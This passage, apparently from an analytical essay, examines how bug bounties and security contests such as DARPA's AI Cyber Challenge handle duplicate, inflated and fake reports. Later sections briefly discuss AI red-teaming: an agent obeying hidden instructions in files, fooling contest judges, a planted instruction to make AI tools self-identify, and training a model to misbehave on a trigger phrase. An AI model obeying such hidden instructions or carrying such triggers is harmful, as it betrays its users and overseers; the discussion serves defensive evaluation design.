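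To claim a bug, a breaking team submitted a test that the organisers' reference program passed and the target program failed, which software checked automatically. An ordinary error was worth 25 points, a crash that violated memory safety 50, and a security violation 100. The builder lost as many points as the bug was worth. Teams that found the same bug shared the points equally. A team gained nothing from submitting several tests that exposed one bug. Each team could submit at most 10 tests against any one program, or five in the third contest.

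Parker and colleagues argue that sharing the points removes any reason for two breaking teams to tell each other about bugs. This is true if no other team knows about the bug, but if others have found it too, the two teams together gain at the others' expense, as in the $400 example. But builders had no reason to leak their own bugs to a breaking team, because they would lose the points the breakers gained.

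The organisers had no reliable automatic way to tell which tests exposed the same bug, so they rewarded builders for showing it. If a single repair made six failing tests pass, the builder lost points for one bug instead of six. Organisers checked that each repair corrected only one conceptual flaw, since a builder could otherwise combine unrelated repairs and claim that all the bugs were duplicates. Most checks took a minute or two.

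Like a bounty payer, a builder in this contest gained when reports turned out to be duplicates. But the builder had to prove duplication with a working repair, whereas a payer can usually just declare it.

| | Gallery log | Cash machine | Multi-user database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests submitted | 24,796 | 3,701 | 3,749 |
| Tests accepted | 9,482 | 2,482 | 2,046 |
| Repairs submitted | 375 | 166 | 320 |
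| Accepted tests that repairs covered | 2,252 (24%) | 966 (39%) | 926 (45%) |

In the gallery contest, each repair covered six accepted tests on average, so a payer who rewarded every accepted test would have paid about six times for each repaired bug. The organisers rejected only 30 of the 375 repairs, and one full-time person ran the contest with two part-time judges.

Many builders repaired nothing, however, which left 7,230 accepted tests in the gallery contest that nobody had checked for duplicates. Parker and colleagues suggest two reasons. Teams far from the lead had little chance of a prize, and students taking the contest as part of an online course may already have had enough points to pass. Breakers who had submitted duplicates against these builders kept the extra points, which distorted other teams' scores. Some builders who did make repairs used several narrow ones where the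 organisers would have allowed a single general one, apparently because they feared rejection, and this also left duplicates counted as separate bugs. The researchers ended up analysing the breakers' scores from before the repair phase.

For the third contest, the organizers added prizes below third place for participants from outside the online course. They paired teams by rank and drew one winner at random from each pair, who received $500 in the pair ranked fourth and fifth and $375 in the pair ranked sixth and seventh. Participation in the repair phase did not increase. The prizes may have been too small, since moving from the lower pair to the higher one raised a team's average winnings by only $62.50. Parker and colleagues think the approach used in a later contest, Git-based CTF, may have been better. Builders in that contest kept losing points at intervals until they repaired a bug.

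The third contest also had a loophole that let breakers inflate severity. If they made a program's stored data diverge from the reference program's, an ordinary error could look like a failure to serve a legitimate user, which counted as a security violation. Five ordinary errors in one program were worth 125 points, but 500 if they were scored as security violations. The organisers noticed the loophole only after the contest. The automatic checks had confirmed that the errors were real but misclassified their severity.

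### How the AI Cyber Challenge penalised wrong answers

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The contestants were automated systems that found and repaired vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Seven teams reached the final, in which their systems ran for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) calculates a team's score on each challenge, meaning each piece of software it had to examine, as

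Score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)

The parts of the formula are:

- VDS, for vulnerability discovery, gives up to 2 points for each input that makes the software crash.
- PRS, for program repair, gives up to 6 points for each patch that works.
- SAS gives up to 1 point for correctly judging whether an alert from a code scanner is real.
- BDL gives up to 7 points for correctly linking a crash, a patch and an alert that concern the same vulnerability, and takes points away for a wrong link.
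- AM is the accuracy multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate.

DARPA rewarded speed by steadily reducing the value of crashes, patches and judgements to half their original value by the deadline. Its accuracy multiplier barely lowered a team's score if 90% of its submissions were accurate, but lowered it by about 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%.

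DARPA counted a redundant patch as inaccurate, but a second input that triggered the same vulnerability as an earlier one didn't count as an error. The second input did replace the first, and it scored less because it came later. These duplicate crashes were useful to DARPA because a patch had to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for that vulnerability.

After a crash on its main scheduling computer, the system built by a team called Lacrosse produced little except more than 1,200 inputs for a single vulnerability. Lacrosse finished with 9.6 points under this rule. If DARPA had awarded points for every working input, the repeated inputs would have earned at least 1,200, about three times the winning total.

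Duplicate crash inputs could still help a team overtake a rival, even though they earned no points. Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, notes in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that a team's crash inputs could defeat rivals' patches and so lower those rivals' accuracy.

The fourth power in the multiplier makes the first few mistakes almost free. Suppose a system has made ten accurate submissions on a challenge, worth 40 points, and could add a last-minute patch that earns 3 points if it works. The table gives the chance of success at which submitting the patch starts to raise the average score:

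| Wrong submissions so far | Multiplier | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.993 | 7% |
| 9 | 0.950 | 13% |
| 19 | 0.816 | 13% |
| 99 | 0.319 | 5% |

The threshold peaks at about 14% and then falls, because a system with a very poor record can lose little more. A 13% threshold is still far stricter than the 1% at which an unchecked report covers a $5 filing cost when the bounty is $500.

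### What the penalty did to the ranking

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final. The group included organisers and members of three teams, among them the winners, but the scores come from the competition's official database.

| Team | Accurate crash inputs | Accurate patches | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 100% | 84% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
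| Trail of Bits | 90% | 79% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 62% | 32% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 80% | 23% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 90% | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 91% | 75% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 100% | 33% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Without the multiplier, Theori would have come second with 227.0 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 220.0. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) lists second prize as $3 million and third prize as $1.5 million, so inaccurate submissions cost Theori $1.5 million. Most of its bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues think its system may have generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

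Teams designed their systems around the scoring rules. All seven submitted each new crash as soon as they had checked that it wasn't a duplicate, because they lost points by waiting and lost little if they missed a duplicate. They submitted patches more cautiously. Four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes they knew about, and one of these, Shellphish, waited at least an hour before submitting. Three teams also wrote patches for suspected vulnerabilities that they could not trigger. Theori held these back for at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if its other patches had been succeeding. Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline.

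Some of this caution was probably excessive. Team Atlanta's system judged a scanner alert only if it matched a crash the system had already found. It judged eight of the 13 alerts, got six right and earned 6.0 points. 42-b3yond-6ug's system judged all 13, got 10 right and earned 9.7. The penalty for errors was so mild that an uncertain answer was usually better than none.

### Ranked prizes, proportional prizes and duplicated search

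Theori lost so much money because DARPA awarded prizes by rank. If DARPA had divided the same $8.5 million in proportion to the final scores, Theori's errors would have cost it about $92,000. Fuzzing Brain's errors would have cost about $81,000, but under the ranked prizes they cost nothing, because the team would have come fourth even without them. Ranked prizes pay for accuracy only when it moves a contestant across a prize boundary, though the gain can then be very large. The Maryland builders who skipped repairs faced the same problem.

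Proportional prizes give all participants a reason to be careful, but also a reason to inflate their count, however far behind they are. Gray Swan's contest combined leaderboards with shared pools, so its participants had incentives from both.

Economists often model such competition with a Tullock contest, in which a person's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* uses a version of it. A proportional split of the prize gives the same average income, so the same mathematics applies to it. Suppose n identical contestants compete for a prize V, care only about average income, and pay $1 for each unit of effort. If one contestant makes effort x and the others make effort y in total, that contestant's average profit is

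V × x / (x + y) − x

More effort stops being worthwhile when V × y / (x + y)² = 1. Since the contestants are identical, y = (n − 1) × x, which gives

x = V × (n − 1) / n²

With four contestants and a $1,000 prize, each spends $187.50 on effort, for a total of $750. If whoever makes the most effort always wins, as in a strict ranking, total effort averages $1,000 in the standard result. Ranked prizes can therefore draw more effort from evenly matched contestants. But when some are far behind, as in the Maryland contests, those contestants may give up.

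If everyone is looking for the same flaw, much of the extra effort is duplicated. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, study this with a model that makes the following assumptions:

- There is one flaw to find.
- Each person decides only whether to search, not how hard, and only that person knows what searching would cost them.
- Each searcher finds the flaw with probability q, independently of the others.
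- The payer gives the prize to one finder chosen at random, so speed doesn't matter.

If n people search, each wins an average of V × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/n before costs. With a $1,000 prize (V) and a 50% chance that each searcher finds the flaw (q), a lone searcher averages $500 and each of four averages about $234. The fourth searcher raises the chance that someone finds the flaw only from 87.5% to 93.75%. Of that person's $234, $62.50 comes from cases in which nobody else would have found the flaw, and the rest would otherwise have gone to the other searchers.

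Gersbach and colleagues prove that a single prize gives the best chance of finding the flaw, but it isn't always best for the payer after accounting for its cost. If the payer split a $1,000 prize into two of $500, a lone finder would collect only $500. Fewer people would search, but the payer would sometimes save money. Gersbach and colleagues also show that inviting more people can lower the chance of success, because potential searchers who expect more competition may stay out. Even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw unless some people can search at no cost or enjoy searching for its own sake.

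A random draw among the finders gives each of them the same average payout as an equal share, so the shared pot in the first example would attract the same searchers in this model. But the model doesn't include false reports or let searchers split a flaw into several findings. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) extends the model to several independent flaws, including planted ones, and keeps the random draw for each.

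*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds that reducing duplicates can leave a company worse off when its model is extended to allow for invalid reports. In the extended model, people who search harder also submit more invalid reports, which take up time the company's staff could have spent searching themselves. Processing these reports more efficiently helps unless the technology costs too much, but penalising them can backfire. One possible reason is that penalties, unlike more efficient processing, discourage searching as well as careless reporting.

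### From crashes to AI misbehaviour

DARPA could penalise inaccuracy because it could easily detect it. The organisers ran each submitted input to see whether it crashed the software, so no team could win points with a persuasive description. They still had to choose the test carefully, because one vulnerability caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some teams' systems tried this one only once and discarded a valid discovery.

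A crash also gives little evidence of whether two discoveries are the same vulnerability. The program shadowsocks-libev had five separate vulnerabilities in a single function, and some systems merged them because their crashes looked so similar. Patches were even harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to repair the vulnerabilities, then had experts review the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts found mistakes in 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

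For AI agents, a forbidden action such as sending a private file can serve the same purpose as a crash, provided the organiser reruns each attack a fixed number of times and sets a pass mark. An accuracy multiplier like DARPA's would then barely penalise honest finders whose attacks sometimes failed by bad luck. With a pass mark of five successes in ten runs, it would reduce the score of a finder whose attacks each work 60% of the time by less than 0.1%. If human judges wrongly rejected 24% of a finder's claims about harmful text, the multiplier would reduce the score by only about 0.3%, though the finder would also lose the points for the rejected claims.

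The multiplier does not protect against false acceptances. The "week-end" entry that fooled Gray Swan's judges would have counted as accurate. A contestant who found a reliable way to fool the judge could have a perfect accuracy record without finding any real flaws.

It would also be difficult to identify duplicate flaws in AI models by checking whether one repair fixes them all. The Maryland organisers could read a change to a program and decide within minutes whether it corrected only one flaw. Retraining a model to refuse one jailbreak may also change how it responds to hundreds of unrelated ones, and nobody can read the new parameters to see how many flaws the training corrected. A developer could retrain broadly and call every attack that stopped working a duplicate.

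The method is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. In the example of the agent that obeys hidden instructions, the developer could change how the agent reads files and show that this one change stops all five attacks while normal tasks still work. An outsider would need to check that the change was specific enough, because preventing the agent from sending any files would also stop leaks with different causes. DARPA ruled out similarly broad fixes in software, such as fixing a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

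## Deposits, reputation and pay for checking

DARPA could penalise inaccuracy in the AI Cyber Challenge partly because there were only seven finalists, none of which could start again under a new name. But almost anyone can submit a report to a public bounty programme. A payer who wants fewer bad reports can restrict who submits them and how often, charge for submissions, or demand more evidence. Each of these measures also turns away some people who have found real flaws.

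### Three policies in one model

Laszka and colleagues used their model of the finder and the payer to compare three policies:

- Accuracy threshold: the payer accepts reports only from finders whose share of valid reports stays above a set level.
- Limit on report rate: each finder may file only a set number of reports in a given period, valid or not.
- Validation reward: the payer charges the finder for each invalid report and can raise bounties to compensate.

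In the first comparison, every finder checks as quickly as the one in the paper's main example, and the bounty stays at 2.07, the best level when no policy is in place. The gains below come from the paper, and the report counts follow from its formulas.

| Policy | Best setting | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Payer's utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.28 | 1.14 | 0.83 | |
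| Accuracy threshold | 74% valid | 0.21 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 70% |
| Limit on report rate | 0.2 reports | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.29 | 55% |
| Charge per invalid report | about 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.41 | 69% |

These gains are simulated. Under every policy the finder searches less and checks more, so the payer loses some valid reports but saves more on processing. The report limit is the easiest to get wrong. Setting it at 0.1 instead of 0.2 lowers the payer's utility to 0.69, which is worse than having no policy.

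### How large the charge has to be

The paper's text and graph disagree about the charge. According to the text, the payer gains nothing until the charge reaches 0.66, but the graph's scale runs only to about 0.2. The formulas settle it. With a charge of δ for each invalid report,

Finder's utility = b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v) − δ × (1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v))

With the example's numbers, the steps are:

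1. Another unit of checking costs the finder 1 and saves 0.8 × δ × I′(v) in charges. The first checks are the most productive, with I′(0) = 20, so checking starts to pay when 16δ > 1, or δ > 0.0625.
2. Above that level, the finder keeps checking until the saving falls to 1. By then the finder has checked ln(16δ) discoveries.
3. An unchecked discovery brings in 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.414 in bounties on average and costs 0.8δ in charges. The finder therefore stops searching after ln(4.14 − 8δ) discoveries.
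4. The finder checks everything once 16δ = 4.14 − 8δ, which gives δ = 0.1725.

The 0.66 in the text may be a misplaced decimal point, since 0.066 would be close to the level at which checking starts.

| Charge | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Payer's utility | Finder's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 0.0625 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 0.18 |
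| 0.1725 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.16 |

If the charge for invalid reports is too small, the finder searches less but still checks nothing, and the payer ends up slightly worse off. Raising the charge above 0.1725 has no further effect, because there are no invalid reports left to charge for.

The finder is worse off unless the payer raises the bounty. In this example, the charge needed for full checking is always one twelfth of the bounty. If the payer raises the bounty to 2.59 and the charge to 0.22, the finder's utility returns to 0.27 and the payer's rises further, to 1.59. At the same ratio, the charge on a $500 bounty is about $42. If filing a report also costs $5, an invented report needs roughly a 9% chance of acceptance to be profitable, compared with 1% without the charge.

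Under the policy, the payer still loses more than a quarter of its valid reports at the original bounty. The example values a real flaw at 10. If that value were above about 17, the payer would do better at this bounty to accept the flood of unchecked reports than to lose those flaws. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure could value a flaw that highly.

### Why the order changes when finders differ

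Laszka and colleagues then added a second kind of finder, who searches equally well but takes eight times as long to check the same number of discoveries. The gains became 31% for the accuracy threshold, 13% for the report limit and 52% for the charge. The payer could also choose a new bounty in these calculations, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. With the bounty held at 2.07, the gain would be about 29% for the charge and about 14% for the best accuracy threshold.

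The threshold does worse because it forces both finders to be equally accurate. To meet the 74% threshold, a finder has to check about 91% of discoveries. The slow checker's first discovery costs 0.10 to find and 0.36 to check that thoroughly, but earns only 0.414 on average, so this finder gives up. The payer is left with 1.41 from the fast checker, compared with 1.67 from both finders under no policy. A lower threshold keeps the slow checker but lets the fast one check less.

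A charge for invalid reports lets each finder choose how much to check. The payer does best with a bounty of about 4 and a charge of about 0.6. At those values, the fast checker checks everything. The slow one checks a little, files about 0.23 valid and 0.79 invalid reports, pays 0.47 in charges, and still gains 0.16. The report limit does worst because it allows careful and careless finders the same number of reports.

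The model assumes that the payer doesn't cheat. A payer who did would gain more under a charge than under the other policies, because rejecting a valid report would let the payer keep the bounty and also collect the charge.

### What happened at HackerOne

HackerOne has used two of the three policies. It introduced reputation points first and limited reports from low-reputation finders three months later. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* gives the share of reports that were real and fixed, and the share that were accurate but either duplicates or not worth fixing. The rest were invalid.

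| Stage | Real and fixed | Duplicate or not worth fixing | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reputation points | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| After reputation points | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| After the report limit | 23% | 41% | 36% |

In March 2016 HackerOne added a signal requirement, which lets a programme accept reports only from people with a good enough record. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* puts the share of invalid reports at 28% when the requirement launched and gives no later figure. If Laszka and colleagues' figure of 25% for the period afterwards is also right, the requirement accounts for about three percentage points of the fall from 54%, and most of the fall came earlier.

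HackerOne had no control group, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. In 2015, 47% of reports to its public programmes were invalid, compared with 15% for invitation-only programmes. A shift towards invitation-only programmes would have lowered the overall share of invalid reports even if nobody had become more careful. Still, that share fell by 14 percentage points when HackerOne introduced reputation points, and the company called the effect immediate.

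In 2016, 10% of finders submitted half of the invalid reports, which is a reason to restrict individuals rather than everyone. But in 2015 the half of finders with better reputations still submitted about 40% of the invalid reports, so a programme can't eliminate invalid reports just by excluding people with poor records.

### How the signal requirement works now

A finder's signal is in effect the average of the points they received for each verdict over the past 365 days. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a valid report earns 7 points and a "Not Applicable" report loses 5. Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, a programme can set any threshold from −1 to 7, and the long-standing default is 0. A finder whose reports are all either valid or "Not Applicable" needs 42% of them to be valid to reach 0, 50% to reach 1 and 67% to reach 3. The model's best threshold, 74%, would correspond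 to a signal of about 3.9. HackerOne describes any threshold above 3 as very restrictive, because only a minority of active finders score that high.

Finders below the threshold get three trial reports to use across all the programmes whose requirements they don't meet. A valid report restores all three. Someone who uses all three without a valid report has to wait 90 days. A beginner whose reports are valid half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, and one whose reports are valid a fifth of the time has about an even chance. The requirement therefore mostly stops careless people, but it also shuts out some competent newcomers for three months, even if the next flaw they find is serious.

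Finders have several ways around the system:

- They can open a new account. Stenberg called the loss of reputation mostly pointless against newcomers to the platform for this reason, and considered bans equally toothless.
- They can withdraw a report before anyone rejects it. Reports that finders close themselves don't affect signal, according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*.
- They can argue for the label "Informative", which costs no points, as some of curl's finders did.
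- They can split a real flaw into several reports. HackerOne doesn't deduct points for duplicates of a finder's own reports.

One report to curl in May 2025 shows the second method. The finder claimed to have found an attack on HTTP/3, a protocol for transferring web pages, and included what looked like output from a debugging tool. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes Stenberg's account that the function named in the report didn't exist and the debugging session was fake. According to CyberInsider, the finder then closed the report as "Not Applicable" and so avoided any penalty.

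HackerOne's points can also encourage finders to exaggerate. A finder earns 15 extra reputation points for a bounty slightly below the programme's average and 50 for one well above it. These points count towards reputation rather than signal, but a high reputation brings invitations to private programmes. When a payer wrongly rejects a report, the finder loses both points and the bounty.

Checking identities makes new accounts harder to open. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* announced that finders must now verify who they are before submitting to bounty programmes. It also reported that the ratio of good to bad reports was improving, in a quarter with a record number of submissions. But HackerOne had introduced other measures, including AI agents that close clear-cut reports, so the improvement can't be credited to identity checks alone. Baran notes in Cyber Security News that public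 disclosure programmes, which accept reports without offering bounties, are exempt. If HackerOne counts curl among these, the new rule doesn't protect curl's maintainers.

Bugcrowd checks identity only after a problem arises. It permanently bans accounts for mass submission, and a banned person who wins an appeal must prove that an individual runs the account. It also reviews any account that files ten invalid reports in a row. If 5% of a finder's reports are valid, any ten have about a 60% chance of all being invalid. If 19% are valid, the average at Sophos, the chance is 12%. A finder can also reset the count with one easy valid report.

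### Deposits and entry fees

Laszka and colleagues described a 2002 proposal by the security researcher Stuart Schechter that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. They objected that this would keep many testers away, and wrote that nobody had put it into practice, though some programmes have since done so.

A refundable deposit works like the model's charge for invalid reports, since the finder loses it only if the report fails. With a $500 bounty and a $5 filing cost, filing pays only if the chance of acceptance is above 1%. A $25 deposit raises that threshold to about 6%, and a $100 deposit raises it to about 18%. A non-refundable fee gives the finder the same reason to discard false discoveries but also takes money from people who report real ones. In the model, it is equivalent for the finder to an equal charge for invalid reports combined with an equal cut in the bounty.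 The payer can cancel that cut by raising the bounty.

HackenProof, a bounty platform used mainly by cryptocurrency projects, lets programmes set their own fee for submitting a report. According to HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements*, finders get the fee back if their report is valid or duplicates a valid one, but "valid" means that the programme paid a bounty. If a programme refuses to pay for a real flaw, the finder therefore loses the fee as well. Refunding duplicates is fair to finders who report a flaw just after someone else, but it also lets a finder split one flaw into several reports and get every fee back. HackenProof may cover the fee for its top 100 finders in urgent cases, but not for newcomers, who are probably more likely to be short of money.

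The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, requires each finder to "burn" (destroy) a small, nonrefundable amount of ether, the blockchain's currency. The foundation doesn't receive the money, so the fee gives it no extra reason to reject reports. But rewards go up to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw and $1,000,000 for a critical one, according to the foundation's *Bug bounty*. If the burn were worth $10, a 0.5% chance of $2,000 would cover it, as would a 1 in 100,000 chance of $1,000,000. As with appeal deposits, a flat fee barely affects someone hoping for the largest prize.

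Immunefi's *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported* advertises "pay-to-submit pricing" as a way to keep spam out, but this is marketing and includes no before-and-after figures. None of these three organisations has published how many valid and invalid reports it received before and after introducing fees, which would show whether fees work.

In a July 2025 post, Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee to report flaws in curl, which he expected to significantly reduce the number of bad reports. But he thought a fee would be hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it, and managing money is painful. Readers of the post added that a finder might publish a flaw or sell it to criminals instead of paying to report it, and that people who file in bulk might treat the fee as a business expense.

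Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, supports deposits despite such objections. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, he suggests about $100, refunded to anyone who made an earnest mistake. The refunds would protect honest beginners, but someone has to decide who was earnest. Cohen expects arguments about that and would switch to a plain fee if they became too frequent. He also warns that fraudsters could set up bounties for fake projects full of flaws, collect the fees and never pay the bounties. At $100 each, 200 reports would bring in $20,000. One reader proposed giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would remove that motive if finders could verify the donations.

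### Required reproduction

A payer can instead require every report to include a working demonstration. Immunefi's *How to Submit Bug Reports That Get Paid* calls for attack code that runs, not a list of steps. The Ethereum Foundation is stricter about bugs in the software that runs its network. Finders must either show the full attack working on a small private copy of the network or supply a test that others can repeat. The foundation doesn't accept tests of one isolated piece of code, because the rest of the network might block the attack. It also rejects demonstrations that start from impossible conditions, such as a network with no validators (the participants who confirm transactions). Similar rules could exclude staged AI failures in which the agent has no honest way to succeed.

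The requirement makes checking part of the work that the bounty pays for. In Laszka and colleagues' model, perfect enforcement would act like an accuracy threshold of 100%. The fast checker would file no invalid reports, and the payer's utility would be 1.41. The slow checker would stop searching unless the bounty rose above 2.5. In practice, the requirement shuts out people who notice a flaw but can't write the attack code, and people who could demonstrate it only by harming a live system.

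Enforcement requires running the demonstration as well as reading it. The fake debugging output sent to curl would have satisfied anyone who only checked that evidence was attached. A reader of Cohen's post who had seen a security competition for CircuitDAO, a cryptocurrency project, said the judges went through hundreds of reports to find a few valid ones. The reader added that chatbots tended to write attack simulations that were hard to follow or disprove. Such simulations give judges more to read without proving anything about the real software.

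CyberInsider reports that Harry Sintonen, a security researcher, thinks some organisations pay for bogus reports because a proper review would cost more. Reviewing a curl report could take 12 hours, which would cost $600 at $50 an hour, while the project's reward for a low-severity flaw was about $500. But each such payment makes inventing another report more attractive.

Reproducing a fault doesn't show how serious it is, and most of Anthropic's scripted reports to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs. Honesty rules don't replace reproduction. According to Brockmeier, when Stenberg added a question about AI use to curl's reporting form, finders answered truthfully for three or four reports and then stopped admitting they had used AI.

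### Planted flaws with known answers

A payer can test whether people check their claims by planting a flaw for which it already knows the right verdict. Readers of Stenberg's July 2025 post suggested adding files to curl's code that look vulnerable but never become part of the finished program. Anyone who reported a flaw in one of these files would reveal that they hadn't tested it. If one in twenty suspicious-looking places in the code were a decoy, a person who filed ten unchecked reports about such places, picked at random, would have a 40% chance of naming at least one decoy.

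The method has weaknesses. curl's code is public, so finders could share a list of decoys, and a scanner could skip files the program doesn't use. An honest beginner might also report a decoy. Another reader suggested hiding an instruction in the code that would make an AI tool mention a nonsensical machine in its report. That would flag anyone who used AI, including people whose tools had found a real flaw, and by 2026 almost every report to curl involved AI.

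Planted flaws could also test the graders. A trusted outsider could train a copy of an AI model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase, then have volunteers report the misbehaviour to graders who don't know about the test. Suppose the volunteers file 20 reports. Graders who wrongly reject 5% of valid reports would have less than a 2% chance of rejecting at least four, while graders who wrongly reject 20% would have about a 59% chance. The test could expose careless or biased graders, but a developer that meant to cheat could refuse it or tell the graders about it.

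### Payment for time instead of results

A payer can avoid rewarding claims by paying contractors a fixed rate to look for flaws. Contractors then earn the same for one finding as for ten, so inventing findings or splitting one into several brings no extra money. They may still exaggerate findings to win more work, or play down a flaw that would embarrass the client.

In the model, a payer that could buy a finder's time at its value elsewhere (W = 1) and direct how the finder spends it would buy 1.10 units of searching and 0.55 of checking. It would receive about 0.50 valid reports and no invalid ones, and its utility would be 2.82, compared with about 1.7 under the best combination of bounty and charge. But this assumes that the finder works hard for every paid hour. With a bounty, the payer doesn't have to trust the finder to do so, and it can reach people it would not have thought to hire.

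In 2026, the cryptocurrency Zcash stopped paying bounties for vulnerability reports but kept a private channel for them and continued to fund audits by a security company, Least Authority. Zcash Community Grants (2026) wrote in *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program* that the bounty had helped fix important problems but was attracting more and more duplicate and speculative reports. It gave no counts, so outsiders can't compare what the bounty and the auditors found for the money.

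The announcement also led one finder to complain that maintainers had accepted a report and then downgraded its severity under criteria they introduced afterwards. The bounty's website had promised that no single organisation would control severity ratings. The finder quoted a maintainer's reply that, as far as he knew, the independent review panel didn't exist, and that nobody had consulted the maintainers about the programme. A committee member then accused the finder of being an AI bot. This is mostly the finder's account, and confusion between two groups could explain the downgrade just as well as bad faith could. Hiring auditors removes the bounty that such disputes are about, but outsiders who still report flaws without pay have even less power to contest a verdict.

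### The remedies compared

In this table, "field" means evidence from a real programme, "model" means a result from Laszka and colleagues' model, and "argument" means reasoning without either. The first column of effects covers both invented reports and honest reports that nobody checked, because the evidence rarely separates the two.

| Remedy | Invented or unchecked | Inflated | Multiplied | Prolonged | Bad-faith rejection |
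|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation points and accuracy thresholds | Fewer, though new accounts evade them (field) | May encourage, as big bounties earn more points (argument) | Little effect if a finder's own duplicates cost nothing (argument) | Can encourage disputes over labels (field) | Hurts the finder more (argument) |
| Limit on report rate | Slightly fewer (field); far fewer at the right setting (model) | May encourage, as each report has to earn more (argument) | Fewer (argument) | May encourage, as a rejection uses up a place (argument) | Hurts the finder more (argument) |
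| Charge or refundable deposit | Far fewer (model) | Little effect if the flaw is real (argument) | Little effect if duplicates get refunds (argument) | May encourage, as more money is at stake (argument) | Encourages if the payer keeps the money (argument) |
| Burned entry fee | Fewer if large enough (argument) | Little effect (argument) | Fewer (argument) | Little effect (argument) | No extra gain for the payer (argument) |
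| Required reproduction | Fewer if the payer runs the test (argument); fake output can evade it (field) | Little effect (field) | Little effect (field) | Fewer disputes about whether a flaw exists (argument) | Harder if others can repeat the test (argument) |
| Planted flaws | Exposes some unchecked reports (argument) | Little effect (argument) | Little effect (argument) | Little effect (argument) | Can expose biased graders (argument) |
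| Payment for time | No bounty to gain (argument) | Weaker motive (argument) | No bounty to gain (argument) | Weaker motive (argument) | No bounty to save (argument) |
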